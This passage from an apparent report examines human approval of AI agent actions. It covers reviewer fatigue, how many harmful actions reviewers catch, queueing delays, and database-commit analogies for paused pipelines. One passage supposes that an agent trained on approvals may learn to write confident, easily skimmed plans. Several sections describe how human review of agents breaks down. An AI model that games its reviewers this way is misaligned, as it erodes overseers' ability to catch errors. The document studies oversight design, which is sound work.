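The finding first appeared in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the authors analysed survey data from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, yet their changes failed just as often as other teams'. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, in a passage quoted by the database software company Redgate, found no evidence that more formal approval was associated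 with fewer failures. It also found support for the idea that approval could make things worse, because teams that need several signatures for each release save up their changes and release them in large, riskier batches.

Other surveys mostly agree. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, although good change management in general was associated with much better availability. In the *2020 State of DevOps Report* from Puppet and CircleCI, the firms with the most effective change management relied more on automated tests and much less on manual approval. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of British financial firms, which found that boards approved over 90% of major changes and that some rejected none in 2019.

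These findings are all correlations. A company with fragile systems may set up a board because its changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit the board brings. The surveys also cover changes made by people, not agents. They are stronger evidence against distant committees than against human judgement, since DORA (2019) recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated checks. A colleague knows the code, can answer the same day, and can satisfy the many regulations that require only that someone other than the author approve a change.

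### The case for supporting human reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people review agents badly but blame the conditions. Plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them, through interfaces that offer little help. Constant prompting leads to quick, automatic answers. Over months, people who rely on the agent also lose practice at the underlying work, and with it the ability to spot mistakes.

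They add that if a developer treats each approval as a sign of success and trains an agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing how the review is done. They suggest that reviewers write down their own view before reading the agent's recommendation, and that agents submit related actions as one batch. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and give approval only to people who don't gain from a "yes". Planting known errors would show when a reviewer has stopped paying attention, though they admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results to read, whereas an agent asks for authority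 to act, and because agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

Evidence from real work partly supports the diagnosis. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. People also left 22% fewer comments per review in their last reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

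Better information seems to help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when they saw the user's original instructions, the history of the files involved and a one-sentence statement of what the action would do. With this information, they took 33 seconds over each decision instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. Organising them well may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure.

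Human catch rates therefore vary enormously with the setting.

| Study and setting | Harmful or unrequested actions that people stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: one dangerous command in a long coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: ordinary prompt, half the requests unsafe | 45.0% |
| Yan: plain-language prompt, 7 of 18 actions beyond the task | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: organised evidence, half the requests unsafe | 75.8% |

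The tasks differ too much to rank the results, and the higher figures come from short sessions in which bad requests were common. People stay alert much more easily when every second request is bad than when one in a thousand is. But the difference between stopping three-quarters of bad actions and stopping a seventh is large, so Anthropic's result doesn't represent human review in general.

The two sides also overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues would let software check whatever needs no judgement and Anthropic would keep people on the most serious changes. They differ over what happens to the human reviewer once software handles the routine cases. Supporters of automated review expect someone with three requests a day to look at each one properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which reviewers tire as requests pile up,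 so that beyond some point sending them more cases makes the system less safe. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. She argued that the more a machine handles by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person. On that view, a manager who no longer sees ordinary price cuts will gradually lose the sense of what one looks like.

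Yan's experiment provides little evidence that fewer prompts help people catch bad actions. A model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and people refused no more of the bad actions than before. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to get tired or lose a skill.

### A test that would separate the two views

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of human oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so a fair test would have to run for months on people's own projects. It would randomly assign teams to four arrangements. In two, people would review everything, with either ordinary prompts or good support. In the other two, an automated reviewer would pass only serious cases to people, again with either ordinary prompts or good support. Someone other than the vendor would plant harmless errors at a low, realistic rate and measure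 how many got through, how many good actions each arrangement blocked, and how long the pipeline waited.

If Anthropic's view is right, the second group should let through fewer errors than the third, even though the third has better tools. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the third group's catch rate should not fall over the months, while people in the second group should get worse at judging the few cases they still see. The fourth group would show whether good support can prevent that decline.

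Such a test is feasible but large. Distinguishing a catch rate of 76% from one of 89% requires roughly 130 planted errors in each group. At one error per 50 reviews, each group needs 6,500 reviews, or 325 from each of 20 people. A person may answer an ordinary prompt in 16 seconds, but a well-supported review takes longer, and the downstream agents wait until it is finished.

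## How far one pause delays the rest of a pipeline

People who run agents disagree about whether waiting for approval is a minor delay or the main thing slowing them down. A six-minute review can delay a job by six minutes or by a whole weekend, depending on how many other requests are open, how many branches of the pipeline have to finish together, and when the request arrives.

### The queue in front of one reviewer

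Suppose a manager takes six minutes on average to review a request, and so can handle ten an hour. If an average of eight arrive per hour, the manager is free a fifth of the time, but the average request takes 30 minutes from arrival to answer. If an average of 9.5 arrive per hour, that time rises to two hours. Requests arrive at uneven intervals, so several can come in during one long review, and a manager who is nearly always busy has little free time to catch up.

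In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to an answer, in hours, is

*T* = 1/(*s* − *a*),

where *s* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and *a* is the number that arrive.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
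| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |

The last column follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of open requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays open:

*N* = *a* × *T*.

This holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit, whatever the pattern of arrivals. A company can also use it to calculate the average wait without timing any requests. If it has an average of 19 open requests and gets 9.5 new ones an hour, the average wait is two hours. If each request holds up three agents, an average of 57 agents are idle.

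The formula for *T* makes the stronger assumptions that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time to an answer would fall to 18 minutes at eight requests an hour and to 63 minutes at 9.5.

Bursts of requests make the delay worse. If a planning agent submits 40 price changes at 9:00, the manager needs four hours to clear them, and the agent waits about two hours for the average answer, even if nothing else arrives all day. A single event can also make a whole fleet send requests at once, as a power cut did with Waymo's robotaxis (covered in a later section).

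When reviewers are near capacity, small changes can greatly affect how long a request waits. Mitchell and colleagues want people to review more carefully, but at eight requests an hour, lengthening the average review from six minutes to seven raises the time to an answer from 30 minutes to 105. At 9.5 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time to an answer from two hours to under eight minutes.

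An automated reviewer that settled half of those 9.5 requests would cut the average from two hours to 11 minutes if the rest still took six minutes each. But the rest would probably be harder. If they took ten minutes each, and the requests it settled would have taken two, the average would fall only to 48 minutes.

### Long runs and parallel branches

A long job can stop often even if each step rarely needs approval. If a run has 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one stop is

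1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The average is one stop per run, but about 36% of runs have none and 26% have two or more. To keep the share of runs that stop below 10%, the chance of a stop at each step would have to be about 0.5%. These figures assume the steps are independent. If a few runs contain most of the risky actions, more of the other runs will finish without stopping.

Parallel branches add a different kind of delay. Suppose four branches each wait for a different person, each wait averages 30 minutes, and a later step needs all four. The average time until the last answer is about 62 minutes. With four requests open, the first answer takes 7.5 minutes on average. The next takes another 10 because only three people are left to reply, then another 15, and the last takes another 30. For *n* branches with an average wait of *m*, the total is

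*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

Ten branches would take 88 minutes. The formula again assumes that the waits are independent and random, with many short and a few long. If one manager answers all four requests in one sitting, the branches wait about as long as they would for a single request. Sending related approvals to four specialists may produce better decisions, but the job then waits for the slowest specialist.

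Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso described the same problem in Google's data centres in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). In their example, a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second for one request in 100. A search that needs answers from 100 such servers takes more than a second 63% of the time. In one real Google service, 99% of individual requests finished within 10 milliseconds, but collecting all the answers took up to 140 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Waiting for the slowest 5% of requests accounted for half of those 140 milliseconds.

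"The Tail at Scale" suggests, among other remedies, sending a copy of a slow request to another server and using whichever answer comes first. In a Google test that collected 1,000 values from 100 servers, this cut the 99.9th-percentile time to collect them all from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2% more requests. A company could likewise send an approval request to a deputy if the first approver hasn't replied within 15 minutes. Unlike Google's interchangeable servers, two people may give different answers, so the software would have to accept one decision and close the other request.

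If an agent's result isn't needed for another hour, a pause of up to an hour doesn't delay the job. Project planners call this spare time slack. If waits are random and average 30 minutes, an hour of slack cuts the average delay to the job from 30 minutes to about four. Frameworks that run a graph in rounds can waste this slack.

### Nights and weekends

These calculations assume that someone is at work. Suppose an agent pipeline runs all week and its requests arrive evenly around the clock. The manager works from 9:00 to 5:00, Monday to Friday, and answers instantly during those hours. The average wait is still about 15 hours, because 76% of requests arrive while the manager is away.

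Weekends cause most of this delay. A request that arrives just after 5:00 on Friday waits 64 hours, and the weekend accounts for 80% of all waiting time but only 38% of the week. Adding 64 hours of approver cover on the four nights between working days would reduce the average wait from 15 hours to 12. Adding 16 hours instead, from 9:00 to 5:00 on Saturday and Sunday, would reduce it to about five.

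The assumption that the manager answers instantly is also too optimistic on a Monday. If one request has arrived every hour since Friday evening, 64 are waiting at 9:00 a.m. The manager, spending six minutes on each while new ones keep arriving, catches up a little after 4:00 p.m.

A company can avoid much of this delay by starting the working day with the jobs that need approval and running the others at night.

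### One person supervising many machines

Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), called this number fan-out. If a robot can work for *n* minutes before it needs attention, and each interaction takes *i* minutes, later studies commonly estimate fan-out as

1 + *n*/*i*.

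While one robot works alone, the person has time to deal with *n*/*i* others. Olsen and Wood tested this relationship in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people guide simulated robots around obstacles. People could run more robots at once if the robots could find their own routes, because such robots needed attention less often.

In practice, people's performance drops before all their time is taken up. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of what was happening. The results suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. The manager in the first example reaches 70% at seven requests an hour, when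 the average time to an answer is still only 20 minutes. A company that monitors only the length of its queue could therefore overload its reviewers without noticing.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation to study how waiting for the operator limits the number of drones one person can supervise. A drone might wait because the operator was dealing with another one, needed time to work out what this one was doing, or hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest cause was failing to notice, a delay that faster reviewing would do little to shorten. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

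The same reasoning applies to software agents. Suppose each agent works for an hour on average and then needs a six-minute review. The formula gives a fan-out of 11. With perfect timing, ten agents would be working at any moment while the eleventh was under review. If the timing is random, on average only about 8.4 are working and each request takes 19 minutes to answer. With 20 agents, only about ten are working and each request takes an hour to answer. Most of the extra agents are waiting for review, though the queue can't grow forever because an agent in a blocking wait makes no new requests.

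*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people as they each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. On assigned tasks, the agent worked for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. On tasks that people chose themselves, the agent worked for 72 seconds and the person for 14. By the formula, one person could run five or six such agents. But the participants were watching a single agent and stepped in when they wanted to, so they didn't have to notice a request or remember what the agent was doing. If those demands cut the number by two-thirds, as in the worst case for drones, one person could manage about two.

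### Anthropic's 80%

The strongest field evidence on waiting time comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour employees worked.

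*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that a person reading at 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so employees in engineering and research have to leave most of that output unread.

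The 80% covers more than approval delays, however. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, explains that the figure includes waits for instructions and direction as well as for confirmation. An agent that has finished its job and is waiting for another counts as waiting, although no approval gate has stopped it.

Overnight idling may also inflate the 80% figure. Suppose an agent works for two hours, waits one hour during the day and then waits 16 hours overnight in an open session. It has spent 89% of the time waiting, but only 33% if the night doesn't count. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the study's count of agent hours leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes. If the 80% includes those waits, it depends as much on when people close their sessions as on how slowly they answer.

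An idle agent isn't necessarily a loss. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent can cost almost nothing, and a person who always has an agent ready never has to wait for one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, engineers' code output rose fivefold in six months, during which their agents may have been idle most of the time. Anthropic is also only one company, and it makes the agents its staff use. The more useful measure would be how much sooner jobs would finish if people answered faster.

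The study suggests that some of the delay is avoidable, because agents don't distinguish urgent requests from trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children who make as much fuss about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Suppose 10% of the 9.5 requests an hour in the first example are urgent and the manager always takes those next. Urgent requests would then get an answer in about 12 minutes on average instead of 120, while the others would take 132. This works only if agents label their requests honestly and accurately.

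### How much of the waiting is for approval

Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code suggests that approvals account for a fairly small share of the stops. When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to have the user choose between approaches, 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The study did not measure how long each wait lasted, and a single approval that takes all night could cause more delay than a hundred quick questions.

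It also found that the median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, although that threshold later fell to about 42 minutes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

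An agent spends a smaller share of its time idle when its turns are longer, unless people take correspondingly longer to check what it did. If a person takes three minutes to reply after every 45-second turn, the agent is idle 80% of the time. If the turns last 45 minutes, the same three-minute reply leaves it idle only 6% of the time.

The most direct evidence on removing approvals comes from Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for merging). If elapsed time were the only limit on their output, that would mean each change took 20% less time. By comparison, removing a wait that took up 80% of the time would have made them five times as fast.

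Even the 25% may overstate the effect, because users weren't randomly assigned to auto mode. Developers who adopt new features early may produce more code anyway or work on projects with less to review. Pull request counts also don't measure the size or quality of the changes.

### A night without human reviewers

Removing human approval can reveal other causes of delay. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another. Another Claude session approved each plan, and two models reviewed each finished change in parallel.

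| Activity | Minutes | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Running interface tests | 292 | 33% |
| Checking the app in a simulator and recording videos | 287 | 33% |
| Model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review | 47 | 5% |
| Everything else | 30 | 3% |

The reviews took about four minutes per feature, but they led to another 289 minutes of fixes and repeated tests. Blahunka considers this worthwhile because the reviewers found 127 problems, including about 36 real bugs. An analysis agent sorted the timings and put an estimated 10% of the time in the wrong category.

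If a person had taken 30 minutes over each review, the run would have lasted about 19 hours, 28% of it spent waiting. But the work ran overnight, while the only human reviewer was asleep. Each feature had to finish before the next began, so the first review would have stopped the whole run until morning.

Blahunka has since begun working on two features at a time and starts each review while the tests are still running. The full test suite takes 6 to 15 minutes, so a four-minute review can finish before the tests do and add no delay. A human reviewer who responds promptly could also finish in that time.

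### Deployed agents that can wait

Many companies have given their agents jobs in which speed matters little. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had built agents already in use or in trials. Of the 53 who answered a question about acceptable response times, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% set no explicit limit.

The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. Fifteen could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. One prepared insurance approval requests for doctors. Teams whose agents took minutes said the agents were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. Only five of the 20 needed to respond in real time, including voice agents that had to keep up with a conversation.

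This is good evidence that a delay of a few minutes is harmless in much of today's work. It is weaker evidence about approvals, because respondents said how long the whole response could take, not how long an agent could wait for a person. A team that accepts a ten-minute response may not accept one held up over a weekend. The answers date from 2025 and came mainly through the researchers' own professional networks and events. Companies may also have avoided using agents for urgent jobs because the agents were too slow, in which case the survey would miss the jobs where delay does the most damage.

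### Which pipelines suffer

Waiting for approval does little harm if a pipeline has one approval gate near the end, nobody needs the result for hours, and the reviewer has time to spare. For example, almost nothing is lost when a report that an agent drafts overnight waits for a manager to approve it at 9:00. The same is true of a long coding job if the agent has enough other work to do while it waits.

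The delay grows quickly when a job has many approval gates in sequence, or when one step needs answers from several people who work separately. It grows fastest when many agents share one reviewer who is already busy most of the day, because adding agents then mainly lengthens the queue. Even a short wait is too long for voice agents, since a caller won't stay on the line for 30 minutes while a supervisor approves a refund.

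In the same pipeline, approval can come in time or too late, depending on when the pricing agent requests it. On a Tuesday morning, the retailer's manager will probably approve the price cut long before the supplier's four-hour hold expires. If the agent requests approval just after 5:00 on a Friday afternoon, the hold expires at about 9:00 that evening, 60 hours before the manager is back at work.

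## What happens to shared state during a pause

When the retailer's manager returns on Monday, the software can restore the pricing agent exactly as it was on Friday afternoon. Supporters of waiting say this makes a pause safe, since an agent that isn't running can't damage anything. Critics reply that suppliers, rivals and other agents keep working all weekend, so the agent resumes with outdated records. Database designers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, because a database spread over several machines sometimes has to wait for a decision while keeping its records consistent.

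### Two-phase commit

Suppose a sale has to change two databases, one for warehouse stock and one for payments. If only one change goes through, the retailer either charges a customer for nothing or gives goods away. The standard safeguard is two-phase commit, in which one machine, the coordinator, collects votes from the others. Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, describes the procedure, which in practice works like this:

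1. Prepare: the coordinator sends the transaction to each database, which does the work provisionally and locks the records involved.
2. Vote: each database replies yes or no. After a "no" it can undo its work at once. A "yes" is a promise to finish the work or undo it, whichever the coordinator decides.
3. Decide: if every vote is yes, the coordinator tells all the databases to commit, which makes the changes permanent. After a single no, they all undo their work. Either way, they then release their locks.

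If the coordinator stops responding after the warehouse database has voted yes, the warehouse database can't commit, because the payments database may have voted no. It can't undo its work either, because the coordinator may have sent the payments database a commit order just before crashing. If the payments database is still running, the two databases can exchange their votes and any orders they received. If it has crashed too, the warehouse database has to wait and keep its locks. Releasing them would let another sale take the same item, and a late commit order would then sell it twice.

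This kind of pause preserves a consistent state but can make data much less available. Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, point out that nobody else can use the locked records in the meantime, so data on a reliable machine may be only as available as the least reliable machine in the system. They consider this unacceptable for many applications.

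### Non-blocking commit and its limit

Skeen looked for a protocol in which working machines never have to wait for a failed one. For each state a machine can be in, he listed the states the others could be in at the same moment. A machine may have to block if that list includes both "committed" and "aborted", or if it includes "committed" and the machine has no confirmation yet that every vote was yes. A database that has voted yes and received no further message meets both conditions.

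Skeen's remedy is an extra step between voting and committing. The coordinator tells the databases that every vote was yes, and orders the commit only after they acknowledge the message. If the coordinator then fails and none of the surviving databases has received the message, no database can have committed, so the survivors can safely undo their work. If at least one of them has received it, every vote must have been yes, so they can all commit.

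This works only if the network never fails and machines can reliably detect when another has crashed. Skeen and Stonebraker proved that no protocol can avoid blocking if the network may split in two and lose messages. Their proof follows a successful transaction from start to finish and considers what each of two machines would do if the network split at each moment. Both would abort at the start and commit at the end. Only one machine changes state at a time, so at some point one would commit while the other would still abort, and a split then would leave them with conflicting records. A designer who can't rule out lost messages has to accept either some blocking or some risk of conflicting records.

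### How an absent approver differs from an absent coordinator

An approval gate looks similar, since several agents have prepared their work and are waiting for one answer, but a missing answer is easier to handle in one respect. The warehouse database blocks because a decision may already have been made without reaching it. If the manager hasn't decided, no agent has permission to go ahead, so the software can treat the request as refused without contradicting a decision.

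The risky interval is between the manager's click and the moment the orchestrator learns of it. If the manager approves two seconds before the time limit and the message takes three seconds to arrive, the approval application records a yes and the orchestrator records a refusal. To prevent this, the approval and the expiry can both write to the same entry, where only the first write takes effect. Databases have a related convention called presumed rollback. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), an industry standard known as XA, requires a coordinator to save a decision to commit before announcing it but doesn't require it to save a decision to undo, so a transaction with no saved decision counts as undone.

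In other respects the manager is harder to replace than the coordinator. Other machines can sometimes work out the coordinator's decision because it follows from the votes. But a manager may refuse a price cut that every agent supports, and no extra step in the protocol will reveal that refusal in advance, so a deputy has to make a new judgement.

An agent's agreement is also less binding than a database's. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often models changed their answers after seeing each other's. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. The changes mostly helped, raising Llama's accuracy from 43% to 79%, but they mean that an agent consulted again after a pause may no longer support a plan it had agreed to.

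A paused pipeline differs from a blocked database mainly in that agents rarely hold formal locks. A blocked database keeps its records safe but unavailable, whereas anyone can usually still read and change the data a paused pipeline shares. The retailer's closest equivalent to a lock is the supplier's hold on the 500 units, which expires whether or not the manager has answered.

### When a participant decides alone

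Databases can't always keep records locked until a coordinator recovers. The XA standard allows a participant that has voted to commit to stop waiting, commit or undo the work on its own, and release its locks. It calls this a heuristic decision. In some products an administrator makes this decision, and Progress' *Understanding Heuristic Completion* describes a person forcing a stalled transaction to finish.

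If the guess is wrong, the records no longer match. The warehouse database might undo its part after an hour and release the item, and then the coordinator might recover and confirm that the payment went through. JBoss' *Heuristic exceptions* calls such a decision "one of the worst errors" that can happen in a transaction system. HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* describes the same outcome, in which one server commits a transaction that another has rolled back. Software may be unable to fix the mismatch, and MarkLogic's *Cleaning Up After Heuristic Completion* tells administrators to take whatever manual steps are needed to restore the data.

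To limit the harm, X/Open requires a participant that decides alone to report what it did, even if its decision matched the coordinator's, and to keep a record until the coordinator tells it to forget the transaction. The coordinator can therefore find all mismatches, though it can't prevent them.

A time limit on approval can leave agents in a pipeline acting on conflicting decisions if each applies its own default. Suppose the publishing agent treats an hour without a reply as a refusal and keeps the old price, while the advertising agent treats it as permission and runs the campaign. Both follow their instructions, but the retailer advertises a price it doesn't charge. The orchestrator should apply one default to the whole pipeline, notify every agent that depends on the decision, and keep a record of the decision until each of them has acknowledged it.

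### Blocking against restarting

By the mid-1980s, simulations had produced contradictory results on whether databases ran faster with locks or with the optimistic method described earlier. *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling* (Agrawal, Carey and Livny, 1987) showed that the results depended largely on how much spare computing power each study had assumed.

They simulated a database with 200 users and compared three methods. With blocking, a transaction that needs a locked record waits for it. With immediate restart, the transaction stops and restarts after a delay. With the optimistic method, it runs without locks and restarts at the end if any data it read has changed. The table shows which method completed the most transactions per second at its best setting. One unit of hardware is a processor and two disks.

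| Conditions | Best method |
|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 units of hardware | Blocking |
| 25 units | Optimistic, by a small margin |
| 50 units or unlimited hardware | Optimistic |
| 1 unit, users pause to think for 1 second during a transaction | Blocking |
| 1 unit, users pause to think for 5 or 10 seconds | Optimistic |

Restarting transactions wastes computing power, which matters only when there is little to spare. With 25 units, the optimistic method at its peak kept the disks busy 81% of the time, but they did useful work only 30% of the time. Blocking achieved the same 30% with the disks busy only 34% of the time. However, blocked transactions often held locks that others needed, so beyond a certain number in progress, adding more reduced the total completed.

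The results most relevant to approvals are for transactions that pause halfway while a person thinks. Each transaction needed about half a second of computing, and blocking performed worse than leaving records unlocked once the pause was ten times as long as the work. An agent that works for five minutes and then waits an hour for a manager pauses for twelve times as long as it works. By this comparison, it should leave shared records unlocked and redo its work if they change.

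However, a restarted transaction in the simulation used only extra computing time, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer can't start again without the customer noticing. Restarting can also take an agent a lot of computing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both classical methods, locking and restarting, on ten jobs designed to make agents interfere with each other, with no human approvals. Agents using locks deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time. Agents that restarted after a conflict were 0.93 times as fast as agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

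Both methods worked less well because agents read far more than they need. An agent may search a whole folder to change one line, and any later edit in that folder counts as a conflict. CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide whether its plan still works and which steps to redo. Agents using CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working one at a time, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of their correctness. The approach depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered.

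When approvals are slow, the two studies together support redoing the reading and planning after the human answers, because a few minutes of extra computing is usually better than keeping records locked for hours. Actions with external effects should come after that, so that a restart never has to repeat or reverse them.

### One pause, hour by hour

In the retailer example, conditions can change during the pause while the agent's saved state stays the same. Suppose the product normally costs $60 and a rival sells it for $45.

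| Time | Event | Pricing agent's saved state |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The stock agent reserves 500 units until 1:00, and the pricing agent proposes $40 | Accurate |
| 10:00 | The advertising agent books a campaign at $40, to start at noon | Does not include the booking |
| 11:00 | The rival cuts its price to $37 | Still lists the rival at $45 |
| 12:00 | The campaign starts while the website still charges $60 | Does not include the campaign |
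| 1:00 | The hold lapses, and the supplier sells the units to another shop | Still lists 500 reserved units |
| 1:30 | The manager approves $40 | Resumes unchanged |

The price hasn't changed since the proposal, so the hash check described earlier passes. The publishing agent then lists a product that the retailer may not be able to supply at $40, to beat a rival who is already cheaper. Refusing to publish the price wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the campaign would still advertise a price that customers couldn't get.

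The rival's price and the supplier's hold are outdated facts, while the campaign is partly completed work. They need different remedies.

### Outdated facts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this fault to what database researchers call a stale read, in which a program acts on a value that has changed since the program read it. In their example, one coding agent reads a file and starts writing code that uses a function in it. A second agent then renames the function, and the program breaks even though both agents did their own jobs correctly. Models make such conflicts more likely because they may take minutes between reading and writing, whereas ordinary software takes milliseconds, and waiting for approval can extend the gap to hours.

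Lyu and colleagues recorded a stale read that took about eight seconds. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software, while another was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy contained the faulty version and was due to start serving customers at the next release. Forbidding the agents to edit the same objects would not have helped, because they had changed different ones.

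The risk grows with the wait and with the number of facts involved. If a proposal depends on *k* facts that change independently, each at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that at least one changes within *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*kλT*).

If a proposal depends on ten facts that each change once a day on average, the chance that at least one changes during the wait for approval is 13% for a 20-minute wait and 81% for a four-hour wait. If every change sent the proposal back for another four-hour approval, the manager would have to review it about five times on average to give an approval that was still valid when it arrived.

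Refreshing the facts when the manager opens the request avoids most of this. If the manager then takes six minutes to decide, the chance of a change before the answer is only about 4%. The manager can also attach conditions to the approved price, such as "$40, provided that the hold is still valid and the rival charges at least $40". The software checks those conditions just before publishing, and if they still hold, it doesn't ask the manager again over a five-cent change in the rival's price.

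A resumed agent can also overwrite other people's work. Suppose the pricing agent copied the whole price list before the pause, and a colleague corrected two other prices during it. If the agent writes its old list back with one change, the corrections disappear. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, defines the general case as two agents reading the same version of an item and both saving changes without rereading it. Numbering each version lets the software reject the second save. This protects the corrections but can't show whether the combined price list makes sense, which *S-Bus* treats as a separate question.

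### Partly completed work

Rereading the facts would have alerted the manager to the lapsed hold, but it wouldn't have stopped the campaign. The sale consists of several actions that make sense only together. The retailer's gate covered the price on the website but not the advertising that depended on it, so the campaign went ahead without approval. A database prevents this by keeping every change provisional until the decision.

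A half-finished job does more harm when it has to wait for a person. In the example, customers see the mismatch for an hour and a half. If the publishing agent had followed the advertising agent within seconds, hardly anyone would have noticed it. The simplest remedy is to put every external action that depends on the approver's answer behind the same approval gate.

Some actions have to happen before approval. The retailer can't ask a manager to approve a sale without knowing whether the supplier has stock. In such cases, the approval request should list what the pipeline has already done and what a refusal would require, such as releasing 500 units or paying a cancellation fee. If the manager refuses, the software can carry out those compensating steps immediately, as in the saga pattern.

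### Two approvals that wait for each other

Suppose the manager won't approve the price until the marketing director approves the advertising budget, and the director won't approve the budget until the manager approves the price. Each request looks like any other unanswered one, but neither person will answer first. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* describes an invented case like this, in which two agents and two reviewers wait for 19 hours before a customer complains.

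The article applies four conditions for deadlock that computer scientists identified in 1971: only one party can hold a resource at a time, each party keeps what it has while waiting for more, nobody can take a resource away from its holder, and the parties wait on one another in a loop. Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. A time limit removes the third condition because it lets the software withdraw one of the requests.

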